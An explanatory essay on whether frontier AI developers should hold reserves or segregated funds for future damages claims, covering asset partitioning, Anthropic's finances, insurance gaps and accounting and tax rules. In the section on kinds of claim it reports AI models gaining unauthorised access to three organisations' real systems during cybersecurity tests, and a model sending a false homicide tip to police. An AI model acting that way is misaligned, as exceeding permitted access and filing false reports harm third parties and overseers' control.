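# Reserves and asset separation for claims not yet made against AI developers

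## Limited liability, separated assets and the kinds of claim a reserve can cover

A company that injures people owes them damages, which it pays out of what it owns. When the damages exceed what it owns, the rest usually goes unpaid, because the injured normally cannot collect from the shareholders. One response is to make the company hold a reserve, which is money it must keep available for a class of claims. People disagree about which claims a reserve should cover for developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It could cover only claims that someone has already made and that the company can put a figure on, or it could extend to harm that nobody has noticed yet, future harm from models already on the market, and disasters that would cost more than the developer is worth.

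### The two sides of asset partitioning

Limited liability is the rule that shareholders can lose only the money they put into a company. Someone who buys $1,000 of shares in a company that later owes $1 billion in damages loses $1,000, and the victims cannot take her house or savings. The rule also protects shareholders that are themselves companies, so a parent company is not normally liable for a subsidiary's debts.

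Hansmann and Kraakman (2000), in *The Essential Role of Organizational Law*, treated limited liability as one half of asset partitioning, the legal separation of pools of assets so that each is available only to its own creditors. Limited liability keeps the firm's creditors away from the owners' personal assets. The other half keeps the owners' personal creditors away from the firm's assets. For example, if a shareholder in an AI developer goes bankrupt, her bank can take over her shares, but it cannot seize the developer's servers or force their sale. Hansmann and Kraakman called the two halves "defensive" and "affirmative" partitioning. Hansmann, Kraakman and Squire (2006), in *Law and the Rise of the Firm*, renamed them "owner shielding" and "entity shielding".

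Entity shielding varies in strength. In a simple partnership, the firm's creditors are paid first from the firm's assets, but a bankrupt partner's creditors can generally force the firm to liquidate. A corporation also protects against this forced liquidation. A charitable trust gives the strongest protection, since the personal creditors of its managers and beneficiaries have no claim on its assets. A fund for accident victims would need about that much protection from the developer's creditors, because if lenders could take its assets, the fund would mostly protect the lenders.

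The commercial purpose of separating assets is to make credit cheaper. Hansmann and Kraakman imagine a company that runs both hotels and oil fields. If a single corporation owns both businesses, the hotels' linen supplier has to worry about oil, which it knows little about, because a bad year in the oil fields could leave its bill unpaid. If each business has its own subsidiary, the supplier only has to monitor the hotels and will probably offer easier terms. But separation also creates a risk for the supplier, because if the hotel company gets into trouble, the parent can strip its assets to benefit the rest of the group, and the legal remedies are imperfect. *Organizational Law as Commitment Device* (2017), which argues for a rival account of company law, concedes that Hansmann and Kraakman's theory has "unrivaled supremacy" among business law scholars.

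Owner shielding is much easier to create by contract than entity shielding. To build entity shielding by contract, every owner would have to get a waiver from every personal creditor. Each waiver would make that owner's borrowing more expensive while benefiting all the owners, so some would secretly skip it and the others would struggle to catch them. Before 1855, English manufacturing companies could not get limited liability by statute, so many wrote it into their contracts with creditors, and the courts came to uphold such clauses. By 1844 England had nearly a thousand joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders.

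A contract clause, though, cannot protect shareholders from the claims of a stranger whom the company injures. Limited liability toward accident victims exists only because the law grants it, and Hansmann and Kraakman considered that part of the grant to be "of very dubious efficiency". Requiring a company to hold money for victims would attach a condition to this legal protection, and it would not disturb any bargain with the victims, since they made none. Lenders would have more reason to object, because they could no longer reach the money set aside for victims.

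### Creditors who choose and creditors who do not

Voluntary creditors, such as banks, bondholders and suppliers, choose to deal with the company. In an earlier article, *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991), Hansmann and Kraakman explained how that choice lets such creditors protect themselves. A lender can check the company's net assets before lending and charge more if they are low. It can ask the shareholders to waive their limited liability, or restrict payouts in the loan agreement. If it dislikes the terms, it can lend elsewhere. An involuntary creditor, typically an accident victim, cannot check the company's finances before the injury, and nobody pays her for bearing the risk that the company will be unable to compensate her.

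Victims also have low priority in US bankruptcy, where they are paid after secured lenders and share what is left with the other unsecured creditors. So among companies of the same size, victims can expect to collect less from those that have borrowed a larger share of their capital.

According to *Against Limited Liability* (LoPucki, 2026), no generally applicable American law requires a company to keep a minimum amount of capital or buy liability insurance, and a parent company can take a subsidiary's profits as dividends before a danger becomes apparent. The owners therefore decide how much of their property accident victims can reach. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it has too few reachable assets to pay the damages it may owe. The paper names AI among the technologies that could make the damage much larger.

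How much harm limited liability does in practice is disputed. Its defenders say it attracts capital and lets small investors spread their savings over many companies without watching each one. Some also question whether many victims go uncompensated. LoPucki relies on an estimate by another law professor, Michael Simkovic, that business owners shifted $4.3 trillion of risk and loss onto third parties in 2017, about 20% of US GDP. That measure is so broad that it gives little idea of how often an injured person wins in court and then cannot collect. Neither side's evidence has much bearing on a single loss that exceeds the value of the company that caused it.

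Many of the people injured by AI will be customers, so it takes some care to distinguish voluntary from involuntary creditors. Hansmann and Kraakman would look at whether people in the victim's position could have assessed the risk before the injury and declined to deal. A bank that builds a developer's model into its software under a negotiated contract could have, so it is a voluntary creditor. An organisation whose network a model breaks into could not, because it never dealt with the developer. Ordinary chatbot users are harder to place. They accepted terms of service, but few can have known much about the risks, so the test probably makes most of them involuntary creditors.

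### Five kinds of claim

An asserted claim is one that the injured person has made against the company. On 13 and 14 October 2026, plaintiffs filed 13 complaints against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists eight suits by state attorneys general, a proposed class action over children's data and four suits on behalf of individuals. In one of the individual suits, the claimants' lawyers, Tech Justice Law (2026), accuse the company of negligence resulting in the death of a 15-year-old. With claims like these, the company knows who is claiming and what for, even if the eventual cost is very uncertain.

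A company may know of an injury for which no one has yet made a claim. In July 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reviewed its past cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations, in one case reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. The company identified the incidents on 24 July and sent notices on 27 July. It could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had detected anything. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic has since notified all the affected parties. Any claim they have is unasserted until they bring it.

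A developer can know about an incident without owing anyone money for it. On 18 July another Claude model sent a false tip about an unsolved killing to a Philadelphia police website during a test. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes the test as performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. Anthropic discovered this on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police were angry about the delay, but the tip had gone into spam and never reached an investigator, so it is hard to see what damages anyone could claim.

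Latent harm is harm that the victim has not yet noticed or traced to its source. The break-ins that Anthropic reported were latent at first. The earliest dated from April, and for most of the time until July neither the victims nor the company knew of them. Then, for three days, the company knew and the victims did not. During those days the harm was both latent and "known but unasserted", because the first term describes what the victim knows and the second describes what the company knows. If a duty to reserve depends on the company's knowledge, a company can limit the duty by not looking for harm. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, raise a similar worry about liability for negligence, which could discourage developers from investigating or documenting the risks of their models.

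A future claim is for harm that has not happened yet but would arise from something the developer has already done. Van der Merwe and colleagues give the example of a developer that releases a powerful system without testing it carefully for misuse or fitting reasonable safeguards. Within months a criminal uses it to write a computer worm that does millions of dollars of damage. The developer might not have to pay for that damage. This depends largely on whether a court finds the misuse foreseeable, and American states could disagree on that, as they have on whether gun manufacturers are liable for mass shootings.

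Some harms never produce a claim. If a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank login, the victim may never learn that AI was involved or whose system it was. Other harms have no obvious plaintiff. Van der Merwe and colleagues mention election interference and damage to the information environment, which do not translate easily into physical injury or lost property. Practical obstacles may also keep victims from suing when the damage is spread across many people or several jurisdictions. No claimant will collect a reserve held for harms like these, and nobody can distinguish them in advance from latent harms that will surface in ten years.

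### Four things that people call a reserve

Suppose a developer expects to pay $2 billion to settle a group of lawsuits. It could "reserve" for them in four very different ways.

An accrual is a liability recorded in the accounts. A developer that accrues $2 billion reports that much less profit, but no cash moves, and it can still spend the $2 billion on chips.

To segregate assets, the developer puts money into a trust, an account or a separate company that can use it only for stated claims. This is asset partitioning for the benefit of claimants. The money should still be there if the rest of the business fails, provided other creditors cannot reach it. In the meantime, the developer cannot use the money to buy chips.

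A limit on payouts to owners stops the developer from paying dividends or buying back shares when that would leave it with less than a set amount. Company law already contains such rules, as Hansmann and Kraakman note, including limits on dividends that would reduce a company's legal capital. The money stays in the company but is not set aside for victims' claims, so the developer can still lose it on a failed product, and a secured lender can still take it before victims are paid.

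Insurance is another company's promise to pay in return for a premium. It is the only one of the four that can bring in money the developer never had. But insurers typically want a cap, and van der Merwe and colleagues think insurers might be unable to cover some catastrophic AI risks because the size of those risks is so uncertain.

A company can therefore record a large accrual while holding no cash, or put ample money in a trust without recording an accrual. Anyone who proposes that AI developers should "reserve" for a harm has to say whether they mean recording an accrual or setting money aside.

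### The narrow rule and the wide rule

The narrow rule requires a reserve only for claims that are specific, asserted and estimable. Some existing practice is broader. US accounting standards, for example, require an accrual even for a claim that nobody has made yet, if the claim and a loss are both probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount. Of the examples above, the narrow rule covers at most the October lawsuits against OpenAI, and only those whose cost the company can estimate.

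The wide rule requires a reserve for likely claims, even if they are unknown, unasserted or have not yet arisen. The break-ins could then count from the moment they happened, and so could the misuse of a model already on the market. The rule leaves out harms that never lead to a claim, unless the reserve is for harm as such. A catastrophe with a small probability is not likely in the ordinary sense, so a defender of the wide rule has to explain whether the size of a loss can make up for its improbability.

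The choice between the two rules depends on who should bear the risk that the money will be gone by the time claimants appear. The narrow rule leaves that risk with people who do not yet know they are exposed to it, while the wide rule makes the company and its owners tie up money now for claims that may never come.

In the hardest case for both reserves and asset separation, a developer has $100 billion of assets, no other debts, and a 1% chance over the period in question of causing $1,000 billion of harm for which it would be liable. It has already released the model that might cause the harm, so any claim is a future claim. Because the developer has no other debts, no lender competes with the victims for the $100 billion. Assuming liability sets aside the arguments about fault and causation that would take years in a real case.

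## What frontier AI developers own, owe and can insure

Unlike the developer in that example, real frontier developers owe a great deal to people other than their possible victims. The best documented is Anthropic, which filed a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. On 2 November it added third-quarter results and a table of its contractual obligations. Much less is public about the finances of OpenAI, its closest rival, which has delayed its own share sale.

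### Anthropic's cash

At the end of June 2026, Anthropic held $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). The combined $131.7 billion was close to the $141.1 billion it had raised in total. Only two non-bank companies, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's Potential Bond Issues May Be Rated Junk Despite $1.1 Trillion Valuation*, citing The Wall Street Journal, gives a lower figure of about $96 billion in cash, apparently from before the share sale. It doesn't date the figure or specify whether it includes short-term investments.

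The November offering roughly doubled Anthropic's funds. Anthropic sold 1.103 billion shares at $83 each and existing shareholders sold about 24 million more, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Buyers paid $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to Anthropic. The company also sold $26 billion of shares privately to seven technology companies, including its suppliers Google, Broadcom and Nvidia. Together, the two sales raised about $117.6 billion for Anthropic before fees. Adding that to the two earlier figures gives a range of $214 billion to $249 billion, less whatever Anthropic has spent in the meantime.

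The same filing shows an accumulated deficit of $132.9 billion, of which $113.2 billion comes from revaluing convertible notes rather than from spending, The Tribune reports. Anthropic had borrowed from investors through these notes, which holders can exchange for shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss. Conversion helps accident victims seeking damages, because noteholders who convert become shareholders, whose claims rank behind those of victims.

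At the offering price, Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion, or $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). That is what investors would pay for a share of future profits, so it shouldn't be added to the company's cash. Anthropic could sell new shares to pay a judgment that investors expected it to survive. If the judgment exceeded the company's value, the new investors' money would go straight to the victims, so it is hard to see who would buy.

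### Suppliers and lenders with claims on the same assets

The November amendment disclosed $895.4 billion of contractual obligations, "substantially all" of it for computing power and infrastructure (quoted in Financial Express, *Anthropic revised S-1*, 2026). Nearly $70 billion is due within twelve months and about $447.5 billion through 2030 (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic’s $900 billion AI spending plan raises junk bond fears*, 2026). The total excludes another $150 billion to $175 billion that Anthropic expects to pay under arrangements with no fixed dollar amount (National Law Review, 2026).

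These obligations differ from a loan because Anthropic gets computing power in return and can pay for it out of sales. Its annualized revenue was $81 billion at the end of October. A year's sales at that rate would cover the next twelve months' commitments but leave little for salaries and other expenses. It made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

Some contracts are also easier to leave than others. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on computing power from SpaceX's AI business, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic’s business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that from 2027 Anthropic can cancel a SpaceX lease with 90 days' notice. A deal with Amazon for at least $110 billion lasts until 2036. Anthropic must pay Amazon, Google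 and Microsoft a combined $252 billion "regardless of actual usage", according to The Wall Street Journal, as quoted in the newsletter thezvi.

If a Claude model caused a catastrophe, Anthropic could lose its sales just as the damages claims arrived, and it would still be bound by its computing contracts. Many of its customers have no long-term contract and could leave at once, and Muppidi and Hirsch report that five customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic went bankrupt, the US Bankruptcy Code would let it reject contracts that neither side had finished performing. Suppliers would then have claims for their losses. Those claims are normally unsecured, so suppliers and accident victims would share the remaining money in proportion to what each was owed.

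Suppose the developer with $100 billion of assets also faces $300 billion of claims from suppliers whose contracts it has rejected. If the disaster did $1,000 billion of harm, the victims collect about $77 billion instead of $100 billion. If it did $100 billion of harm, they collect $25 billion instead of the full $100 billion. The suppliers' claims therefore reduce victims' compensation by the largest proportion in disasters that the developer could otherwise have paid for.

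The size of those claims is uncertain. A supplier that rents the same chips to another customer loses much less than the face value of the contract, which could shrink the claims a lot while chips are scarce. The reduction would be smaller if the disaster also frightened customers away from other AI companies or led governments to restrict those companies.

Anthropic's borrowing is small next to its computing contracts, but some of it is secured and so ranks ahead of both groups. In September a group of banks agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion over five years, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic mum on investment grade as it warns of more debt* (2026). The banks have guarantees and security interests, which they give up if two of the three main rating agencies rate the company investment grade. Bond-fund managers expected ratings just below that. At the end of June Anthropic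 also owed Amazon $6.2 billion in convertible notes and had the option to issue $77 billion more to Amazon, Broadcom and Google.

Anthropic will never own some of the chips it uses. The Business Times describes two financing deals, worth $35 billion and $63 billion, in which a separate company borrows money, buys chips and rents them to Anthropic. This is asset partitioning in favour of lenders. The separate company's creditors can claim the chips but Anthropic's victims cannot, and any unpaid rent becomes another claim on the assets Anthropic does own. Anthropic has begun to buy some hardware, which victims could claim unless it pledges that too.

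By comparison, Anthropic has recorded only a small liability to people who have already sued. It settled a copyright case brought by authors for $1.5 billion plus interest. It paid $300 million in 2025 and had recorded the other $1.2 billion as a liability by the end of June, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* (2026). That liability was less than 1% of its cash and short-term investments. Music publishers, Canadian authors, news publishers and Reddit also have cases pending, and the filing gives no total for what these might cost.

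Someone who sues in 2030 over a model released in 2026 therefore cannot rely much on the 2026 balance. Anthropic raised the money to spend it, largely on computing, and its contracts require it to pay about twice its current balance by 2030. New revenue will replace the money if the business does well, but otherwise the claimant may find that the cash is gone and Anthropic still owes its suppliers.

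### What insurers will cover

Insurance could bring in money that suppliers have no claim to, but it may not cover the worst cases. Anthropic has warned investors that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity for a catastrophic incident, as quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. It also said it might be unable to get cover for some AI liabilities on reasonable terms, or at all, according to National Law Review. People who sell insurance largely agree, which matters because the warning alone would be weak evidence. A company selling shares has good legal reasons to list every risk its lawyers can think of.

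OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in October 2025, according to a Financial Times report that Dey summarised for Reuters. One of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was significantly lower, but all of them agreed that the cover fell far short of the potential losses from the lawsuits against the company. Even $300 million would have paid only a fifth of Anthropic's settlement with the authors. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money in a captive insurer, an insurance company it would own. Unless a captive buys cover from outside insurers, it can pay out only the money its owner has put in and the returns on that money.

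A year later the coverage limits on offer were still small. Munich Re, one of the world's largest reinsurers, sells a policy for errors by AI models that pays up to $50 million, according to *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. Large companies usually combine policies from many insurers, so a developer could buy more than $50 million of cover in total. But George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, told the Journal that the biggest developers are willing to pay for billions of dollars of cover and that nobody sells it. Specialist insurers put the developers' potential liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions. These insurers have an interest in high estimates, but Lewin-Smith was admitting that his own industry could not supply what customers wanted.

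Insurers are also excluding AI from ordinary policies. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in 2026 and is considering others for AI agents. By mid-year, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. A filing lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many policies contain it, and the article describes the rollout so far as limited. Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has told insurers that exclusions would be a step backwards and that it will advise clients to seek cover elsewhere.

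These exclusions mainly affect businesses that use AI, but they may also affect developers. For example, a patient might be injured after a hospital relies on a model's advice. If the hospital's insurance policy excludes generative AI, the patient has to collect from the hospital's own assets or try to collect from the company that built the model. Losing insurance as a source of payment gives claimants another reason to sue the developer.

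Specialist AI policies fill only part of this gap. Some cover a named model used for a declared purpose, and others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer cannot explain, as Bloomberg Law notes. Taken literally, such an exclusion could deny cover for most uses of a frontier model, since even developers cannot fully explain why their models do what they do.

### Could developers pay $20 billion?

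Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, tested whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion liability. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research, and favours compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks. A developer's ability to pay affects safety as well as compensation. A company cannot lose more than it has, so if it might do more harm than it can pay for, the threat of damages gives it too little reason to be careful.

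On the 2026 figures, Anthropic could easily pay $20 billion from its cash and short-term investments, without selling anything else or asking suppliers to wait for payment. That sum was about 15% of those holdings in June, and less than a tenth of what it had after the November offering if spending in between was modest. Insurance would contribute very little, since it would take 400 policies at Munich Re's limit to reach $20 billion.

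Google held even more cash than Anthropic at the end of June and has other large businesses to draw on. It could also pay a $20 billion bill, so long as the victims' claim is against a company in the group that has the money. OpenAI is harder to assess from outside. It raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Nairametrics. At that valuation, it could raise $20 billion by issuing new shares worth about 1.6% of the company, but an accident that forced it to raise the money would also lower its share price. A small developer with $1 billion would leave 95% of the bill unpaid.

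A $20 billion liability is no longer a good test of whether the richest developers are judgment-proof. Anthropic would probably start to have difficulty paying in the low hundreds of billions, or lower if suppliers' claims arrive at the same time. If the harm were $1,000 billion, its liquid assets would cover at most a quarter of the loss, even if the victims got every dollar. Once damages are large enough to wipe out the company, its shareholders lose the same amount whether the harm is $300 billion or $1,000 billion, so the threat of damages gives them no financial reason to spend more on preventing the larger disaster.

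### Whether developers would owe the money

Having the money helps victims only if a court would make the developer pay, and much of that law is unsettled. Besides the disputes over foreseeable misuse, it is unclear how much protection AI companies get from Section 230, the 1996 federal law that largely protected websites and social media companies from liability for what their users posted. AI companies may get less because their models contribute materially to the content, according to a Moody's Analytics report cited by Hindustan Times. If so, they face a greater risk from lawsuits than the previous generation of technology companies did.

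Legislation could reduce what developers owe. Illinois SB 3444, a 2026 bill that OpenAI backed, would as introduced protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish its safety protocol and a transparency report, and must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. A qualifying developer would therefore owe nothing for critical harms it caused through negligence, but could still owe damages for smaller harms caused the same way.

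Such a rule would also reduce many reserves to zero. If a developer would not be liable for a $1 trillion disaster, neither the narrow nor the wide rule would require it to hold anything for the victims.

The first American state laws aimed specifically at frontier developers, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, were signed in 2025. They require large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. As signed, neither law requires a developer to buy liability insurance or hold a reserve for people its models might injure.

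## The rule that only specific, asserted and estimable claims need a reserve

Without a special duty to hold money for victims, an American AI developer deals with possible damages under the same accounting standards, tax law and company law as an ordinary manufacturer. The narrow rule summarizes how these three usually treat uncertain claims. No single statute states it, and all three depart from it in places. Accounting standards can require an accrual before anyone has made a claim. Tax law usually allows a deduction only when the company pays, later than the narrow rule would allow it. Company law has exceptions, such as Delaware's requirement that dissolving companies provide for some claims nobody has made yet.

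### When US accounts record a loss

American companies follow ASC 450-20, part of the Financial Accounting Standards Board's (FASB) accounting code. Under this standard, according to Deloitte's guide *Loss Contingencies and Commitments*, a company must accrue a loss if it is probable that it had incurred a liability by the date of the accounts and it can reasonably estimate the amount.

"Probable" means the loss is likely, but the code gives no percentage. Deloitte puts the threshold at 70% or more and notes that accountants in practice treat a chance of 10% or less as "remote". If the chance falls between the two, the loss is "reasonably possible", and the company records nothing but must describe the claim in the notes to its accounts and either estimate the possible loss or state that it can't. A remote loss normally needs no note.

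Suppose a company will probably lose a lawsuit and expects to pay between $3 million and $9 million. If its best estimate is $4 million, it accrues that amount. If no figure in the range is better than any other, it accrues the minimum, $3 million, and discloses that the loss could be $6 million higher. In another of the code's examples, a company facing a $200 million patent suit expects to settle for between $10 million and $35 million, and records $10 million. Recording the minimum is a cautious way to report a loss, but a fund of that size would leave claimants short whenever the true cost was higher.

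The company must also accrue a loss for an unasserted claim if somebody will probably bring the claim and win, and the company can estimate the amount. A drug company that discovers a safety hazard in pills it has already sold may therefore have to record a loss before any patient complains. The same could apply to an AI developer that learns its model has been giving users dangerous dosage advice.

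Disclosure has a separate test. If no potential claimant has shown awareness of a claim, a company doesn't have to disclose it unless someone will probably assert it and there is a reasonable possibility that the company would lose. People who don't know they have been harmed are unlikely to claim, so a company has less to report when the harm is well hidden.

Tax debts are treated more strictly than injury claims. Deloitte gives the example of a company that has failed to collect sales tax for 15 years and doubts that the authorities will ever notice. It must still record the debt, on the assumption that the authorities know all the facts, because the law already requires it to pay. A company that has injured people without their noticing can take their unawareness into account when deciding whether it needs a reserve.

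With enough claims history, companies can estimate future claims from people who have not yet come forward. Some asbestos defendants accrue for the next 20 years of claims and tell investors that they can't estimate claims beyond that. They typically base their estimates on years or decades of settlements, a record that no AI developer has.

The code rules out accruals for general business risks. A company with a fleet of vehicles can't accrue for injuries its drivers will cause next year, even if it can predict the total quite accurately. Likewise, a developer can't accrue this year for injuries its chatbot might cause next year. US accounting therefore forbids reserves for claims over future injuries, which goes further than the narrow rule that a company need not reserve for them.

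### The international standard and past events

Most other countries require or allow listed companies to use the standards of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Under the IASB's *IAS 37 Provisions, Contingent Liabilities and Contingent Assets*, a company records a "provision" when it has a present obligation from a past event, will probably have to pay, and can reliably estimate the amount. "Probably" means more likely than not. A company with a 60% chance of losing a lawsuit would normally record a provision under IAS 37 but only disclose the claim under US rules.

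The amounts can differ too. Where every figure in a continuous range is equally likely, IAS 37 uses the midpoint, so a range of $3 million to $9 million would lead to a reserve of $6 million instead of $3 million. For large groups of similar obligations it uses expected value, which multiplies each possible cost by its probability and adds the results. In the standard's example, a manufacturer would pay 1 million if all its products had minor defects and 4 million if all had major ones. It expects minor defects in 20% of them and major defects in 5%, so it records 400,000, even though any one product will probably have no defects. A developer with millions of users might have to reserve for small individual claims in the same way, if the events behind them had already happened.

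That condition is the main reason future harm is excluded, because the obligation must exist regardless of what the company does next. A company that has polluted a river must provide for the clean-up, but one that will need smoke filters in its factory next year has no obligation yet, since it could change how the factory operates. The company doesn't need to know whom it owes, and the creditor can be the public at large. IAS 37 could therefore require a provision for damage that a model has already done to unidentified people, but not for a disaster that the developer fears may happen.

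The IASB (2026) was still working on amendments to IAS 37 at its meeting on 18 November. According to an IASB presentation, the proposals would require companies to recognise some provisions earlier, but they keep a past-event condition.

### The end of catastrophe reserves

Insurers once argued that they should be able to accrue for future hurricanes. They could predict the average frequency and cost of catastrophes well enough to set premiums, so they thought they could estimate the losses well enough to record them. FASB's *Statement of Financial Accounting Standards, No. 5, Accounting for Contingencies* (1975), the origin of ASC 450-20, specifically prohibited such reserves.

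The first reason was that most policies last a short time, and an average over decades is a bad guide to what will happen in one policy period. The second was that if no hurricane has struck by the end of the year, the insurer doesn't yet owe anyone for one, and this would be true even if forecasts were perfect. Once a hurricane has struck, the insurer must accrue for probable claims that it can estimate, including those that policyholders have not submitted.

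The 1975 standard also stopped ordinary companies from accruing for risks they had chosen not to insure. Many companies without fire insurance, for example, had deducted an imaginary premium from their profits each year, then charged the cost of any fire to the accumulated balance. *FASB Statement No. 5*, a 1982 article in the *Financial Analysts Journal*, objected that FASB had overreacted. The standard also said that companies generally need not disclose that they were uninsured, so investors often got no warning to replace the misleading accrual. ASC 450-20 still does not require an AI developer to disclose that its insurance would cover very little of a catastrophe. Anthropic gave this warning in the risk factors of a share prospectus, where securities law calls for such disclosures.

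### Tax deductions usually wait for payment

Since 1984, section 461(h) of the US Internal Revenue Code has generally stopped companies from deducting a liability before "economic performance", which for damages owed to an injured person means payment. A developer that accrues $2 billion in such damages in 2026 and pays them in 2029 reports the loss to investors in 2026 but normally deducts it in 2029.

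Delaying the deduction until the damages are paid keeps companies from profiting from the time value of money at the government's expense. A company that could deduct $1 billion now for damages it would pay in 30 years would save $210 million in tax at the 21% federal rate. Invested at 5%, that would grow to about $908 million before tax on the interest, enough to pay most of the damages. Companies would also have a reason to overestimate the damages.

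Paying the money into a qualified settlement fund generally counts as payment, but moving it into another of the company's own accounts doesn't. A court or government agency must approve the fund, and the event behind the claims must already have led to at least one claim. The fund can then cover other victims of the same event who have not come forward.

Congress has also made exceptions for losses that companies only anticipate. The accumulated earnings tax is a 20% penalty on profits that a company keeps beyond its business needs so that its shareholders avoid tax on dividends. Section 537 counts reasonable amounts kept for "reasonably anticipated product liability losses" as a business need, so a company can save for injuries that nobody has claimed for without paying the penalty. But it can't deduct what it saves, and nothing requires it to save.

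The exception may not fit AI well, because it covers injuries that happen after the company has given up possession of the product, and a chatbot runs on servers the developer owns or rents. A model that customers download would fit better, if courts treat it as a product at all. In either case, a developer could argue that saving for claims was a reasonably anticipated business need under the general test.

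Section 468A lets owners of nuclear power stations deduct money they pay into a dedicated decommissioning fund, within limits approved by the tax authorities, long before anyone dismantles the reactor. This departs from the practice of waiting for payment, but it is a weak precedent for AI catastrophes. Nobody knows whether a given AI model will ever cause a catastrophe, whereas every reactor will eventually need dismantling and only the cost and date are uncertain.

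### Anthropic's copyright settlement and a disaster that has not happened

Anthropic downloaded the books at issue in its copyright settlement from pirate libraries in 2021 and 2022. The books' authors then had a possible claim, but it remained unasserted until three of them sued in August 2024, as Mezha's *Anthropic погодилася виплатити письменникам $1,5 млрд у справі про порушення авторських прав* reported. The lawsuit made the claim specific and asserted. It was much harder to tell whether a loss was probable, because the courts had not settled whether training AI on copyrighted books was lawful.

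In June 2025 a judge ruled that the training was fair use but ordered a trial over the pirated copies, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2025). In July the court let the three authors represent the other writers whose books Anthropic might have taken. By then a loss was arguably probable, though its size was very uncertain. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For the roughly 500,000 works that the settlement later covered, the range was $375 million to $75 billion. If no figure in that range had been a better estimate than any other, ASC 450-20 would have required an accrual of $375 million, a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay.

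The settlement terms, about $3,000 per work, became public in early September 2025. Under US accounting rules, an offer to settle normally creates a presumption that a loss is probable and sets a minimum for the accrual. The claim would therefore have passed both accounting tests by the time Anthropic offered the $1.5 billion, if not before, and Anthropic did not have to wait for the court's final approval in July 2026 to record the liability.

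Any tax deduction would follow the payments. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), citing court records, reports that Anthropic paid $450 million on 19 August 2026, after paying $300 million in 2025. Another $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or within 30 days of a "qualifying funding event" if that comes first. Whether November's share sale counts as one depends on the definition in the settlement agreement.

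The narrow rule would have required no reserve for most of the roughly four years between the first downloads and the settlement. Anthropic could not have paid $1.5 billion at the start, since by mid-2022 it had announced only about $704 million of funding in total. The authors could collect because Anthropic grew so much before it had to pay. It raised $13 billion the same week the settlement terms came out.

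This could support either rule. A duty to set aside $1.5 billion in 2022 would have required more money than Anthropic had, and might have prevented the growth that later let it pay the authors. But most start-ups don't grow like that. If Anthropic had failed in 2023, the authors would have had the same claim against a company with almost nothing left.

A developer with $100 billion of assets and a 1% chance of causing $1,000 billion of harm accrues nothing for that harm under ASC 450-20 or IAS 37, because the model has been released but the injury has not happened. No victim exists yet, so the claim is neither specific nor asserted. The developer cannot take a tax deduction either. Even if someone treated the 1% chance as the probability of a loss under ASC 450-20, the loss would count as remote.

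The expected harm is nevertheless $10 billion. The developer's expected payment is only $1 billion, because it cannot pay more than its $100 billion. The victims bear the other $9 billion of expected loss. The developer's balance sheet shows neither amount. If the disaster happens on 30 December, the developer may have to record a liability in that year's accounts before anyone sues, but by then it is too late to save the money.

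### The argument for the narrow rule

The reasons behind these accounting and tax rules can be assembled into an argument about reserves:

1. Honest accounts list what a company owes now, and it does not yet owe anything for an accident that has not happened.
2. Companies that can record losses for vague future claims can use them to hide profits.
3. Money held for claims that may never come sits idle.
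4. Courts would have to guess the size of claims that nobody has made.
5. So a company should have to hold money only for claims that are specific, asserted and estimable.

The premise about honest accounts is right for future accidents. A balance sheet that mixed debts with losses the company only fears would be hard to use. Governance Intelligence's *New look costs* similarly explains that requiring an estimate keeps out amounts so uncertain that they would damage the integrity of the accounts. The premise gives less support to the narrow rule's requirement that a claim be asserted. If a company has already hurt people who will probably sue, leaving out the cost makes the accounts less honest, which is why both ASC 450-20 and IAS 37 can require companies to record it.

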